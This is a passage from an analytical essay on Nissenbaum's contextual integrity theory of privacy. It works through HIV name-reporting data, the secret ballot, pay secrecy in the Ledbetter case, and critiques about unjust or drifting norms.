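The deal probably passes if the good only has to exceed the harm, because the company's earnings are large and the calls are a small nuisance. It also passes if it only has to avoid making education worse. It fails the 2010 test unless the school can show that something about the pupils' education will improve.

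The strict test suits a theory that presumes in favour of established norms. If "no worse" were good enough, companies could replace one norm after another without benefiting pupils, and families would have to learn the new terms each time. The strict test can still allow a change that only saves money, because Nissenbaum (2015) counts frugality among the values of health care, along with patient autonomy, equal access and non-discrimination. If a hospital sends appointment reminders by text message instead of by post, the new practice can be superior because it is cheaper and works equally well, even though it brings a phone company into the flow and does not improve treatment.

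The school could say the same about its free software, since the savings would pay for more teaching. The evaluator then needs to know whether the school could save the money in some other way. Nissenbaum says to compare established practices with "novel alternatives or competing practices", so the evaluator can consider options besides the one proposed. A practice that improves on the old norm can still be worse than a less intrusive version of it. For example, if the company would also supply the program for a small fee and no marks, the school has little reason to hand them over.

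The company's forecast that pupils will do better does not demonstrate that they will, but a trial in a few classes, with the families' agreement, might.

### Privacy and trade-offs

On Nissenbaum's definition, an appropriate flow of information takes no privacy away, so she denies that people give up privacy for something more valuable when an evaluation favours a new practice. For this reason, in the 2010 extracts, she defends disease reporting by what it does for health care and not by weighing the patient's interests against everyone else's.

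Her distinction matters because a general trade-off would let anyone with a large enough interest justify access to a patient's records. For example, a country's employers might together gain more from screening out sick applicants than those applicants would lose. Health officials who trace an outbreak and employers who reduce their sick pay costs both benefit from patients' information, but only the officials are preventing disease, which is one of the purposes of medicine.

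This is still partly a trade-off, because the patient with tuberculosis loses confidentiality so that other people don't catch the disease. Nissenbaum's 2007 essay acknowledges that evaluators must sometimes "frame tradeoffs" and describes some ends as trumping certain dangers. Within health care, a patient's willingness to speak freely competes with the need to stop contagion, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

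She does not rule out every interest from outside the context. She still counts gains to employers among the effects on the people concerned, and the 2007 essay holds that a threat to contextual ends must "weigh heavily" against a change, which implies that other considerations can count in its favor. Her claim is best read more narrowly, as saying that information can move without reducing privacy and that outsiders cannot justify a new flow just by wanting it, however strongly.

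### Disease reports and secret ballots

One of her cases is the rule in many countries that doctors must tell health officials about patients with certain infectious diseases. The patient may get an unwelcome call, and a few people may put off seeing a doctor, but officials can find the source of an outbreak, such as a restaurant with poor hygiene, and stop it from spreading. Reporting is justified because it serves the same purpose as confidentiality, which protects health by encouraging sick people to come for treatment.

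openDemocracy, a political website, accepts that doctors may report a COVID-19 diagnosis to the health authorities but argues that they should not broadcast it to the patient's neighbourhood or sell it to advertisers. People who expected their neighbours to be told would have a strong reason not to take a test, so telling the neighbours might not prevent more infections, even though they could then keep their distance. The justification for sharing a diagnosis therefore covers a doctor's report to an official, and anyone who wants to send the diagnosis elsewhere needs a new justification.

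Suppose a government proposes to publish how each citizen voted. Anyone could then check the count, and fraud would be harder. But employers, parties and relatives could punish people for their votes or buy them. In her 2007 essay, Nissenbaum defends the secret ballot partly because it gives a chief executive and a mail clerk an equal voice, however unequal they are elsewhere. Her 2015 article adds that democracy depends on the autonomous preferences of citizens. Publishing votes would make the count more accurate, but votes cast under pressure would reflect those preferences less well, so the proposal fails.

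Individual consent would not justify breaking ballot secrecy, which has to apply even to voters who would gladly give it up. If voters were allowed to prove how they voted, they could sell their votes, and anyone who declined to offer proof would invite suspicion.

Members of parliament and congress, however, vote publicly. Nissenbaum admits that this may expose them to some of the pressures from which the secret ballot protects citizens, but argues that open government and accountability matter more. Representatives vote on behalf of their constituents, who need the record to decide whether to re-elect them. The type of information is the same as in an election, but the voter has a different role, so the norm serves a different purpose.

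Someone who agrees with Mill that ordinary voters also hold their votes in trust for the public will not accept this contrast. Mill's view has few defenders now, and the history of coercion at open elections is strong evidence against his conclusion that voting should be public. But whether citizens owe others an account of their votes depends on what elections are for, and the evaluator has to answer that with political argument.

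### Reporting HIV infections by name

Nissenbaum writes in 2007 that we are "well guided by history and experience" in contexts as old as medicine and democratic citizenship. Even in medicine, people sometimes have to decide about a new practice with little evidence. In the 1990s American states disagreed over whether doctors and laboratories should report people with HIV to the state health department by name.

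States already collected the names of people with AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection. Since someone can carry HIV for years before developing AIDS, those reports showed where the virus had been spreading some time earlier, and officials wanted to know where it was spreading now. According to the CDC survey report *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection*, 32 states had extended reporting by name to HIV infections, and others were considering it.

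The established norm was that a clinic kept a positive result confidential, and many public clinics also offered anonymous tests. Under the new rule, the law required a doctor or laboratory to send the patient's name and diagnosis to the state, which did not pass the names on to the CDC. This new flow was a breach and needed an evaluation, because someone who felt well and took a test had no reason to expect a report. A defender could describe it as a small extension of the exception for AIDS, but that exception covered people who were already very ill.

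Opponents argued from contextual ends. The American Civil Liberties Union predicted that reporting by name would backfire because the loss of anonymous testing would discourage people from getting tested. Untested people get no treatment and do not know that they might infect others, and officials cannot count them. If enough people avoided testing, the policy would fail to achieve its own goals.

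The CDC's survey asked people about this directly. In 1995 and 1996, interviewers in nine states approached people in gay bars, on the street among those who injected drugs, and in clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. The analysis covered 2,370 people who had tested negative or had never taken a test. They said how likely they were to take one in the next year under various rules. For every 1,000 people, the answers come to:

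- 840 who would probably take a test if it was anonymous and nobody reported the result
- 720 if there was no anonymous test but still no reporting
- 730 if there was no anonymous test and clinics reported results under a code
- 610 if there was no anonymous test and clinics reported results by name

The drop from 840 to 610 therefore has two causes of about equal size. Ending anonymous tests accounts for 120 people and using names for 110. Reporting by code seems to have deterred nobody.

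These people said what they intended to do, and the interviewers had not chosen them at random. In October 1998, California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* reported on a study of what people actually did. Allyn Nakashima and colleagues at the CDC compared the number of people tested at publicly funded sites in six states in the twelve months before and the twelve months after reporting by name began. The table gives the percentage change.

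| State | Everyone | Gay and bisexual men | People who inject drugs | Heterosexuals at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | −10.5 | −4.3 | −15.0 | +10.5 |
| Michigan | −2.0 | +5.3 | −34.3 | +225.1 |
| Nebraska | +15.8 | +19.6 | +1.7 | +5.7 |
| Nevada | +48.4 | +12.5 | +18.9 | +303.3 |
| New Jersey | +21.3 | +22.4 | −0.6 | +462.9 |
| Tennessee | +62.8 | −4.1 | +16.6 | +603.8 |

Testing rose overall in four states and fell in Louisiana and Michigan by no more than the researchers expected from earlier trends. Nakashima and colleagues concluded that the policy did not appear to affect the use of testing at these sites.

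Testing fell among some of the groups most at risk. In Tennessee, fewer gay and bisexual men came for tests even though total testing rose by more than half, and in Michigan the number of drug users who took tests fell by a third. Many things besides the new rule may have caused these declines, and some of the groups may have been small. But a state's total cannot show whether the policy deterred the people it was most important to reach. Counts from public sites also miss anyone who went to a private doctor.

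Some people may have delayed testing rather than avoided it. In the CDC's survey, 35% of untested gay and bisexual men in states with reporting by name gave fear of it as one of their reasons for not getting tested, compared with 11% elsewhere. Very few in either group called it their main reason, and that difference was not statistically significant. *Does HIV reporting by name deter testing?* (2000), based on interviews with 2,404 people from the same three risk groups, concluded that the policy may have led some people to delay. The ACLU cited figures showing that people in states with reporting by name had an average CD4 count of 225 when they tested positive, compared with 304 in states with no reporting. CD4 cells are the white blood cells that HIV destroys, and a lower count usually means a later diagnosis, though the states may have differed in other ways, such as access to doctors.

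Most people also did not know the rule. In states with reporting by name, only 19% of respondents could correctly say what their state did. New York introduced its law in June 2000, and The Royal Gazette's *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter from testing* reported that testing had not declined. POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, noted that only a quarter of those interviewed in New York knew about the law, and that 5% gave it as a possible reason to avoid or delay a test. If everyone in that 5% knew about the law, they made up a fifth of those who did.

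This weakens the reassuring results, since a policy that deters few people because few have heard of it might deter more as the news spreads. Stable numbers at the clinics are evidence about whether the policy undermines the ends of health care, but they do not show that patients accepted it. People who took a test believing their names would stay at the clinic decided based on a false assumption, and that counts against the policy on grounds of autonomy even if they would have come anyway.

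The verdict here depends on whether reporting by name had to be better than the practice it replaced or only no worse. The studies of testing rates mostly support the claim that it was no worse for testing. Even flawless studies of this kind could not have shown that it was better, because they measured a possible harm and not a benefit.

Supporters expected health departments to use the names to warn patients' sexual partners and bring patients into care. In a study by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 1999), people who had tested anonymously told an average of four partners about their infection. The average was also four for people whose names had gone to the health department, including any partners the department contacted for them.

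That leaves better statistics on the epidemic as the main benefit. They help officials direct prevention to the places where the virus is spreading. But the ACLU argued that coded reports, together with sample surveys, would serve this purpose without names. If codes counted cases as accurately as names did, reporting by name would be better than having no reports, but not the best option. The case for names would be stronger if clinics often left codes incomplete or officials counted the same person twice.

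On this evidence, reporting by name narrowly passes the 2010 test if it produces better statistics than codes do and anonymous tests remain available. Anonymous tests matter because people who fear being reported can still get tested. The CDC strongly recommended that every state provide them and, according to *CDC recommends all states make anonymous HIV testing available*, made them a condition of funding unless state law prohibited them. Eight of the nine states in the survey offered them. The case for reporting by name was much weaker in Mississippi, which did not.

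Whether a flow of information is justified can depend on where it happens. *Stigma reduction in relation to HIV test uptake*, a review of research in poorer countries, cites work on Uganda and a few other African countries that links compulsory reporting to lower testing rates. Some of those countries also had laws against homosexuality, so a leaked name could lead to prosecution. *Understanding attitudes, barriers and challenges in a small island nation* examines plans for compulsory reporting in Barbados, where people said confidentiality was hard to maintain in such a small society and believed clinics had broken it before. Fear does not always keep people from getting tested, however. Men interviewed in Ottawa for *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* believed that the local health department openly shared information with the police, yet the study found no significant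 change in testing after the media covered a prosecution.

### Whether reasonable judges would agree

James Rule, whom Prégent cites on the choice between norms, doubts that an analysis like this can settle a dispute. In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), he argues that most norms are volatile and contested, especially in fast-changing areas like privacy, and that thinkers favour readings that fit the values they already hold. He suggests that policymakers like the theory partly because it is so flexible. It helps them calm conflicts between companies and privacy advocates, but it has produced few, if any, recommendations that both sides could accept.

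Diamantis makes a similar complaint about the evaluation. A judge who sincerely wanted the right answer would have to consider freedom, democracy, wealth, efficiency, security and other values. None of these has a settled meaning, and Nissenbaum does not rank them or say whether the ends of a context matter more than general values. Since every flow of information promotes some value, Diamantis suggests that the theory may leave no clear-cut violations, and that the side with better lawyers will benefit from the confusion.

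The HIV figures support part of this. Two judges could follow the procedure with the same table, make no factual mistakes, and still disagree about the policy. One who thinks the first duty of health care is to prevent disease in the population would approve it, because testing rose in most states and officials learned more about the epidemic. One who puts equal access first would reject it, because testing fell among gay and bisexual men in Louisiana and Tennessee and among drug users in three states.

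Nissenbaum (2015) expects contextual ends to resolve such conflicts. She writes that freedom will prevail over security in some contexts and security over freedom in others, depending on the facts and on the context's goals and values. This works for elections, where publishing votes would damage the central purpose. It does not help the two judges, because her list of health care's purposes includes both prevention and equal access.

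But Diamantis exaggerates in suggesting that no violations are clear-cut. If a clinic sold HIV diagnoses to advertisers, it would harm patients, burden vulnerable people, and discourage testing. Someone could say that the sale promotes efficiency, but no serious ranking of the values would let that outweigh these harms.

The presumption in favour of the existing norm also settles cases where the values conflict. Whoever wants to break the norm must show that the new practice is better. If reasonable rankings of the values give opposite answers, that person has not shown it, and the norm stands. A judge who applied this rule would reject the unmodified HIV policy but approve one that kept anonymous tests and reported cases by code, if codes worked. The rule favours whatever is already established, which is a problem when the established norm is bad or a company has gradually shaped it. It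 also doesn't help where no norm exists.

### Narrower lists, rankings and rival theories

One repair Diamantis considers is to shorten the list of values. According to Diamantis, computer scientists and lawyers who use the theory often do this already, evaluating only the values that matter to their own field. But a short list may leave out what is wrong with a practice. If the HIV evaluation had covered only harm and autonomy, nobody would have had to ask whether the burden fell unequally on gay men and drug users.

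A separate list of values and aims for each context works better than one list for all contexts. For health care, a judge could start with Nissenbaum's four values of autonomy, frugality, equal access and non-discrimination, plus the aims of curing and preventing disease. An employer's profits are not on that list, so a judge who uses it cannot decide for the employer just because the sums are large. The list would not stop the two HIV judges from disagreeing, but it would limit what they could disagree about. The choice of context would then matter even more, because a company that persuaded a judge to treat its health app as ordinary retail would face a list that is easier to satisfy.

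Another repair is to rank the values. Diamantis gives the example of a rule that puts each person's dignity first unless a great deal of efficiency or security is at stake. In the HIV case, the rule protects the patient's name unless the epidemic puts enough at stake, so the judge must still decide the question the two sides were arguing about. Without the exception, the ranking would give a clear answer, but it would also forbid doctors to report tuberculosis if a report offended the patient's dignity even slightly, which few people would accept.

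A ranking can still be useful if the evaluator treats it as an assumption to test. The evaluator states which value comes first, reaches a verdict, and then reverses the order to see whether the verdict changes. The ban on selling diagnoses to advertisers holds under any plausible order. The verdict on the original HIV policy depends on the order, and seeing where it changes helps the evaluator find what to fix. The judge who cares most about equal access objects that the policy drives away people at high risk, so the state can keep anonymous tests for them. The judge who cares most about prevention gives up little with this change, and both might approve the amended policy without agreeing on a ranking.

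Diamantis fears that such repairs would turn contextual integrity into a different theory, because a single preferred value would replace the integrity of the context. This objection holds for one universal ranking, but it is weaker against lists and rankings that vary with the context, which Nissenbaum's own remark about freedom and security seems to suggest.

Defenders of contextual integrity can also reply that other theories have the same problem. Diamantis accepts that judges disagree about what counts as consent or as public, and does not claim that any rival is better overall. But Diamantis argues that a theory which adds democracy, dignity and wealth to these already ambiguous concepts must, as a matter of mathematics, leave more questions open.

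The mathematics does not show that adding values makes a theory less determinate, because a further consideration can reduce disagreement by breaking a tie. Two judges who think that publishing votes has roughly equal benefits and harms may agree at once when they consider how it would affect elections. More values make a theory less determinate only when they support different conclusions, or when a lawyer can choose freely among them.

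The rival theories also look more determinate than they are, because they answer only part of the question. On a consent theory, reporting HIV cases by name without permission is plainly a violation, but a court or legislature must still decide whether public health justifies it, and will consult much the same values as contextual integrity does. Contextual integrity is equally clear at the first stage, since the report breaches the norm of confidentiality. A fair comparison would be between complete decisions. Consent can also give a clear answer that is wrong. It would treat the agreement of 270,000 Facebook users as sufficient, even though data about millions of their friends was taken too.

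Simpler theories still have an advantage when a company never tells customers that it collects their data. A court that applies a consent rule can decide against the company without hearing any argument about efficiency. Under Nissenbaum's procedure, the company can make that argument and pay experts to make it well. Legislators who want to protect people from such companies may therefore do better to use contextual integrity to write specific rules, such as a ban on selling test results, than to ask judges to carry out the whole evaluation in each case.

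Researchers could measure how often evaluators disagree. There is little evidence so far because, as Kumar and colleagues found, researchers in their field rarely go on to the evaluation. A study could give several dozen evaluators with different politics the same flow, norm and evidence, then compare their verdicts with those of a second group who applied a consent rule. If the evaluators' politics predicted their verdicts better than the evidence did, Rule's argument would be the stronger one.

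## When the established norm is unjust or has drifted

Nissenbaum's procedure compares a new practice with an established norm, so it is most reliable when the norm is sound. Some norms protect the people who least need protection, and others have shifted to permit what they used to forbid. In both cases, the information flow that most needs scrutiny may be one that follows the norm.

### Pay secrecy

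Lilly Ledbetter worked for nearly twenty years at a Goodyear tyre factory in Alabama, mostly as a supervisor. By her account, the company told its staff not to discuss their pay. Near the end of her time there, she received an anonymous note comparing her salary with those of three men in the same job. She earned $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in that job earned $4,286.

The note breached an established norm in many American workplaces, where only the employer knows everyone's salary and colleagues don't discuss their pay. The three men were the subjects, a colleague was the recipient, and the men had not agreed to the disclosure. An evaluator would therefore start with a presumption against whoever sent the note.

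The men's losses were small, though they may have felt embarrassed, and they had some reason to expect secrecy. *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?* argues that existing informational norms bind people mainly after they join a practice, because joining signals that they accept its rules. On that view, the men had a complaint against the colleague who sent the note, but the company could not use that complaint to justify imposing the same rule on new hires.

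But the breach also showed Ledbetter that she was underpaid. Congress had outlawed paying women less than men for equal work in 1963, but a worker can hardly use that right without knowing what the men earn. Secrecy also gave Goodyear an advantage in bargaining, since it knew every salary and workers knew only their own. The ends of a workplace are more open to dispute. An employer might say that secrecy keeps the peace, and there is some evidence for this. When the economist David Card and colleagues told some University of California staff about a website listing their colleagues' salaries, those who earned less than their peers became less satisfied with their jobs. But an employer who keeps the peace by hiding unlawful pay is serving its own ends, not those it shares with its staff. For these reasons, the breach was justified.

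Ledbetter sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against her. The law gave her 180 days to complain about a pay decision, and Goodyear had made the decisions that mattered years earlier. Because pay was secret, she did not know in time that she had grounds to complain.

Pay secrecy is an old custom, but its age earns it little deference, because its victims need the hidden information to discover the harm.

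A society can reject pay secrecy without publishing everyone's salary. Since 2006, Danish law has required larger firms to give their staff average pay figures for men and women, which changes the type of information shared and doesn't reveal any individual's pay. Norway does publish individual incomes from tax returns, but since 2014 people have been able to see who looked them up, and searches have fallen steeply. American law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay, but not supervisors such as Ledbetter.

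Norms about the home have hidden worse things, including violence. In 1874 the Supreme Court of North Carolina said that when a husband's violence caused no permanent injury and showed no malice or cruelty, it was better to "draw the curtain" and leave the couple to forgive each other. A neighbour who reported such violence broke a norm that people defended in the name of family life. Families need confidentiality because people would confide less at home if their quarrels became public. But that confidentiality is meant to let family members trust each other, and a wife whose husband beats her with impunity has already lost that trust. The purposes of the family context therefore supported reporting the violence.

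### Who sets the norms

Unlike Ledbetter, who did not know how the norm harmed her, some people know that a norm harms them but have no say in it. In *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, McDonald and Forte (2020) argue that a group's norms tend to suit those who are most free to take part in it, and that researchers who judge privacy by those norms overlook everyone else. They work in human–computer interaction, where contextual integrity is popular.

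Their main example is Wikipedia and similar projects, where volunteers work together in public. One team interviewed contributors who had privacy concerns. A medical student had stopped adding material on women's health because she did not want the pushback. Another contributor, who feared unwelcome attention in Iran, her home country, asked non-Iranian friends to post anything that might seem political. A second team interviewed the organisations that run such projects and found that they saw anonymous posting mainly as a way to make it easy for newcomers to start. That team then read the English Wikipedia's public mailing lists, where worries like the student's seldom came up in discussions of anonymity. The people with the strongest reasons to want protection were staying out of the discussions that could have provided it.

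An evaluator who looked for Wikipedia's norms in those discussions would find real agreement, but the people who agreed risked little by posting in public.

People's conduct can also mislead an evaluator. Someone who banks on a public computer may look careless but have no other computer to use. McDonald and Forte think that much apparent indifference to privacy is really a sense of futility, and that observers who call it ignorance are blaming the victims. If they are right, evaluators will often be wrong to treat widespread use of a service as a sign that people accept its terms.

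McDonald and Forte trace the problem of unjust norms to Walzer, whose idea of separate spheres Nissenbaum borrowed. Walzer holds that justice in a community depends on the meanings its members share, and he relies on dissent to correct shared meanings that favour the powerful. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied that dissent is least likely where domination is most complete. A thoroughly unequal society whose members have all absorbed their rulers' ideology would therefore come closest to meeting Walzer's standard of justice. McDonald and Forte argue that norms of information flow have the same defect.

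The objection is sound against the descriptive half of contextual integrity. It is weaker against the whole theory, because an evaluator must also consider justice and equality, and Nissenbaum no longer commits herself to Walzer. McDonald and Forte go too far when they write that the theory assumes a violation affects everyone in a context equally, since the evaluation covers who bears the losses. But researchers in their field seldom carry out the evaluation, so the criticism does apply to much of the work that uses the theory.

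McDonald and Forte want researchers to draw on intersectional feminism, which studies how disadvantages such as race and sex compound each other, and on queer Marxism, which adds an analysis of class. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on either theory, is to make vulnerability a central concept and deliberately sample the people a privacy violation would hurt most. An average rating can hide these people's answers. For example, if 95 of 100 users of a social network rate the display of real names at 1 on the scale from −2 to 2, and five who are hiding from violent former partners rate it at −2, the average is 0.85, which looks like approval.

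A sampling plan needs some limit on who counts as vulnerable, because the word means little if it covers everyone. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a 2025 symposium where the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri raised this problem. Malgieri describes vulnerability as layered. Everyone shares a minimum, and people who depend more heavily on others or on a platform have further layers. He suggests that the greater the imbalance of power, the less it should take to count someone as vulnerable. The five users in hiding would easily qualify under this approach.

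### Harm without a breach

A wider sample shows that some people reject a norm. It doesn't help when a technology does harm without departing from any norm at all, which is van de Poel's other objection to O'Neill's version of the theory. He gives three kinds of case:

- Coal plants damage the climate, but when companies first built them there were few norms about the environment to break.
- Digital technologies can strengthen existing injustices and imbalances of power while everyone follows the rules.
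- Social media mix friendship, work and public debate, so people no longer know which norms apply. Van de Poel thinks this may call for new norms, and that existing ones cannot tell us whether the mixing is desirable in the first place.

A privacy practice can do more harm as it spreads, even if each flow of information stays the same. American employers may obtain a job applicant's credit report with the applicant's written permission. Suppose one employer in ten does this, and then a cheaper service leads nearly all of them to do it. Each report still concerns an applicant, comes from a credit bureau, contains the same fields and goes to an employer with permission, so none of the five parameters of contextual integrity has changed. But someone who fell behind on loans after losing a job could once apply to employers that didn't check credit, and now few such employers remain.

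O'Neill grants that some harmful technologies do not threaten contextual integrity. Even then, the evaluator completes the remaining steps of her procedure, including a verdict that can rest on values the society rejects. In a society that values only industry and wealth, for example, an outsider or a dissenter could go through the earlier steps, find nothing wrong, and still condemn a coal plant because nature has value in itself. For social media, she suggests treating the whole society as a context, so that mixing friendship with work is a violation at that level if it undermines ends that people share.

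Her reply works for credit reports. Applicants want work and society wants people to repay their debts, and universal credit checks get in the way of both. An evaluator following O'Neill would find this in the steps on individual and shared ends. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's protocol would miss it, because the flow conforms to the established norm.

It works less well for the coal plant. The objection there depends on an evaluator who already disagrees with the society, and most evaluators are members of the society they judge. O'Neill leaves room for the dissenter's argument but cannot ensure that anyone raises it. Okin's point applies here too, one step later in the procedure.

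### How norms drift

A norm that was once sound can also drift. Before Nissenbaum had published the full theory, the Canadian legal scholar Lisa Austin warned in *Privacy and the Question of Technology* (2003) that social conventions change and that "we could become used to the various forms of public surveillance". Philip Agre had made much the same point to Nissenbaum, and it is a problem for any complaint about surveillance that rests on convention alone. Boa (2009), in a study of how Canada's Supreme Court reasons about surveillance, quotes Austin's advice to look instead at the distinctive features of a technology, which can help to show what is at stake. For street cameras, these would include permanent, searchable recordings.

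*Privacy Nicks* (2024), by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, argues that American privacy law has the weakness Austin described. As surveillance becomes routine, the threshold for rejecting the next intrusion rises, so in effect the law allows whatever people will tolerate. "There is no rule to stop us from tolerating everything," they write. Nissenbaum's theory is close to the law on this point. In the extracts from her 2010 book that Internet2 posted, she calls the courts' test of a "reasonable expectation of privacy" a close ally of contextual integrity.

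Diamantis describes how a company could exploit this. People notice and resist an abrupt change, but a gradual one provokes no lawsuit, and once expectations have adjusted, the new practice becomes the standard for judging the next. Suppose a company's sharing of customer information is scored from 0 (it shares nothing) to 100 (it shares everything), and customers notice only a change of more than 5 points from what they are used to. If the company starts at 0 and adds 4 points a year, letting customers adjust each time, it reaches 40 after ten years without a complaint.

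Diamantis concludes that the company would be in the right under the theory at every step. That is true of a court that waits for someone to sue, but less true of the procedure itself. Suppose a pharmacy chain first keeps purchase records to handle refunds, then uses them to send its own discounts, then shows them to drug makers without names, and finally adds the names. Each step after the first changes the recipient, the type of information or the terms, so an evaluator who compared the flows would record a breach each time, however small. But customers cannot see these changes and have no reason to ask for an evaluation. The comparison also misses some changes, such as keeping the same records for 35 days instead of 30.

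In her 2010 book, as Diamantis quotes it, Nissenbaum concedes that the framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that the structure of contexts would be robust enough, and their norms effective enough, to keep a society from "throwing away privacy in tiny bits". Diamantis does not consider this a response, and it is at best a prediction. That prediction seems more likely to hold for the secret ballot, which officials and laws protect, than for online shopping.

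Nissenbaum's better answer is that norms must be legitimate. She wrote in 2015 that a theory of privacy must separate the expectations that deserve to be met from those that don't. Even if patients came to expect clinics to sell their records, the sales would discourage them from speaking openly.

This gives an evaluator a standard independent of habit, but it has limits. The protocol applies the standard only to flows that break an established norm. The ends of a context can also shift along with its norms, as Nissenbaum says of values in her 2010 book. If people come to think of medicine as one more consumer service, selling records will no longer seem to betray its purpose. Evidence also becomes harder to collect over time. When a clinic starts selling records, researchers can count the patients who stop coming. Thirty years later, there may be no clinic left that doesn't sell records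 to compare it with, and nobody will know what patients would have told a doctor they trusted.

### Errors that last

Diamantis adds that even careful and impartial judges would gradually shrink privacy. Suppose a company shares data more freely than the norm allows and a customer sues. If the judge wrongly forbids the practice, the company can change a detail and try again, and some customer must then bring a new case. If the judge wrongly permits it, customers cannot force a second hearing, because only the company can alter the practice. People then adjust to the practice, and it becomes the norm.

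Repetition can get an illegitimate practice past judges who are usually right. Suppose every version of a practice is illegitimate and judges rule correctly nine times out of ten, each time independently. The chance that they approve at least one of ten versions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure would be lower because real cases are not independent, since a judge who has seen nine versions will be suspicious of the tenth. But Diamantis notes that most American privacy statutes do not let individuals sue at all, so many versions go unchallenged.

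Some of this is true of any legal standard, since a company can also redraft a consent form ten times. Diamantis claims more specifically that judges who apply a fixed standard, such as consent, can return to it after a mistake, whereas contextual integrity gives them no way back to the earlier norm. Precedent would not help much either, because decisions under the theory are specific to their contexts. A customer's win against a pharmacy would not set a precedent for insurers. This also limits the damage, since a bad ruling about pharmacies does not bind a court hearing a case about hospitals.

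An error can last whenever the losing side cannot easily try again, and that side does not always want secrecy, so the claim that only errors against privacy last is too simple. Ledbetter wanted information to flow, and the ruling against her favoured an employer that had kept it hidden. Her case also shows that legislation can correct such an error, which Diamantis does not discuss. Congress overturned the ruling in January 2009, less than two years later, by treating each unequal pay cheque as a new violation. People whose data a company has shared with a broker are less likely to get this kind of help, because few of them will become national figures, as she had by then.

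### Fixed prohibitions

Diamantis suggests that some practices should stay forbidden even if people get used to them, possibly including facial recognition in public spaces. Portland, Oregon, banned many uses of it in 2020. Such a rule keeps the norm for one practice from drifting and leaves a judge nothing to weigh. Diamantis doubts that contextual integrity could include a rule like this, because Nissenbaum limits her prescriptions to particular contexts.

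The larger difficulty is that a ban on a technology covers good flows as well as bad ones. Facial recognition could be used to track people at a protest, but it could also help a blind person recognise a friend in the street. A legislator can use the five parameters to write a narrower rule, for example that no one may identify strangers in public from their faces and pass the result to the police without a warrant. This prohibition fits the theory quite well. It is a norm that legislators have evaluated once and decided not to reopen every time customs change.

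Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin, whose proposal Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise, would set a minimum standard for information flows in every context. They derive it from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Under their proposal, a flow is unjust if it pushes any of ten core capabilities, such as bodily health, emotions or affiliation with others, below the level that human dignity requires, even if it improves another capability. Their example is a flow at work that supports employees' health but damages their relations with others.

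The minimum would cover both unjust customs and drifted ones, because it applies whether or not a flow breaks a norm. But judges would have to decide how much affiliation dignity requires, which would bring back some of the discretion that fixed rules are supposed to remove. The minimum could also forbid too much. In a village that shuns people with tuberculosis, a patient might lose nearly every relationship because of a doctor's report to the health authorities. The best response would be to send the report and protect the patient from exposure, but a strict reading of the minimum might forbid the report. A short list of specific bans is less ambitious but easier to apply.

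When legislators make a rule permanent, any mistake in it also lasts. A nineteenth-century legislature that wanted permanent rules for the home might well have shielded it from public view, as the North Carolina court wanted to do.

### An earlier baseline

Another remedy is to compare a practice with the norm as it stood before the drift began. On the scale from 0 to 100, a judge who measured from the starting point would notice the drift in the second year, when the total change reached 8. O'Neill's rule that newer norms earn a weaker presumption also supports this approach.

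An evaluator who could take the norm from any year could get almost any answer. Earlier norms were also often worse, and going back far enough would restore open voting. A reasonable choice is the last time the people affected knew about the practice and could realistically have refused it. For the pharmacy chain, that is probably when it kept records only for refunds.

Even then, the old norm should only reopen the question. Customers might have learned in the meantime that the discounts were useful and did no harm. To find out, researchers could repeat a vignette survey every few years with the same flows, and Apthorpe and colleagues showed that such surveys are cheap. If approval of a flow has risen, however, the ratings alone will not show whether people have come to like the practice or have given up resisting it. Given McDonald and Forte's point about futility, researchers could also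 ask respondents whether they think they could refuse. If approval rises while fewer respondents think they could refuse, the evaluator should treat the new norm as drift.

### Review without a breach

The most direct remedy is to review norms even when nobody has broken them. *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?* compares contextual integrity to a judge's perspective, which suits disputes about the past but gives little help to someone who wants to revise a practice. The paper instead starts from what the relationship between patient and doctor, or researcher and participant, should ideally be, and argues on that basis that people are entitled to a copy of their sequencing data. It answers the objection that most people could not interpret the data by recommending that laboratories include basic information with it, and puts the cost at about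 €170 a request.

Regulators could not examine every custom in this way. They would do best to start with norms written by the people who benefit from them, norms whose effects are invisible to the people they harm, and information flows that have become much more common without changing in kind. Pay secrecy is an example of the second, and usually of the first. Employers' credit checks are an example of the third.

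Review can weaken good norms as well as bad ones. If companies could request a review of medical confidentiality every year, each review would be another chance for a regulator to make the mistake Diamantis fears. The right to request a review should therefore belong to people whose information is at issue, people who need information that others are withholding, and regulators acting on behalf of either group. A company that wants a norm changed can still propose a new practice and show that it is better.

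## Technologies meant to replace existing customs

A company that wants to break a norm has to show that its new practice is better than the established one. This is harder to judge when the company also wants to change what people expect. The makers of a companion app, for example, may want people to confide in software as they now confide in friends. If they succeed, few users will still find it odd that a company stores their confidences, so an evaluator will no longer be able to cite users' expectations as a reason against the app.

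### Three situations

Some products do an existing job in a new way. Prégent gives the example of virtual assistants that help doctors, and accepts that an evaluator can judge these assistants by the norms that governed health care before they were introduced. If an assistant types up a consultation, the clinic owes the patient the same confidentiality as when a secretary typed the notes.

Other products break a norm on purpose. Suppose the founders of a website want to end pay secrecy, so they invite employees to post what they and their colleagues earn. The founders would still have to justify the breach, and O'Neill's scale suggests how strong their justification must be. The site's popularity would be weak evidence in their favor, because once most of a firm's staff have posted their pay, anyone who stays silent seems to have something to hide, and some people will join even though they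 preferred the old custom.

Sometimes no norm covers a practice. For example, a phone can record how quickly its owner responds to messages, and software can use this to estimate how impulsive the owner is. The evaluator has no custom to compare this with, so they evaluate the practice directly.

One product can create information flows of all these kinds, so the evaluator should classify each flow rather than the product as a whole.

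### Whether judgement has to wait

Prégent argues that Nissenbaum's procedure cannot judge a socially disruptive technology, meaning one that changes the norms and values of a context so deeply that the old ones no longer clearly apply. Prégent's examples include civil aviation, the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. Whether a technology is disruptive depends partly on the society. Aeroplanes changed life in the United States in the early twentieth century but did not disrupt countries that had no civil aviation yet.

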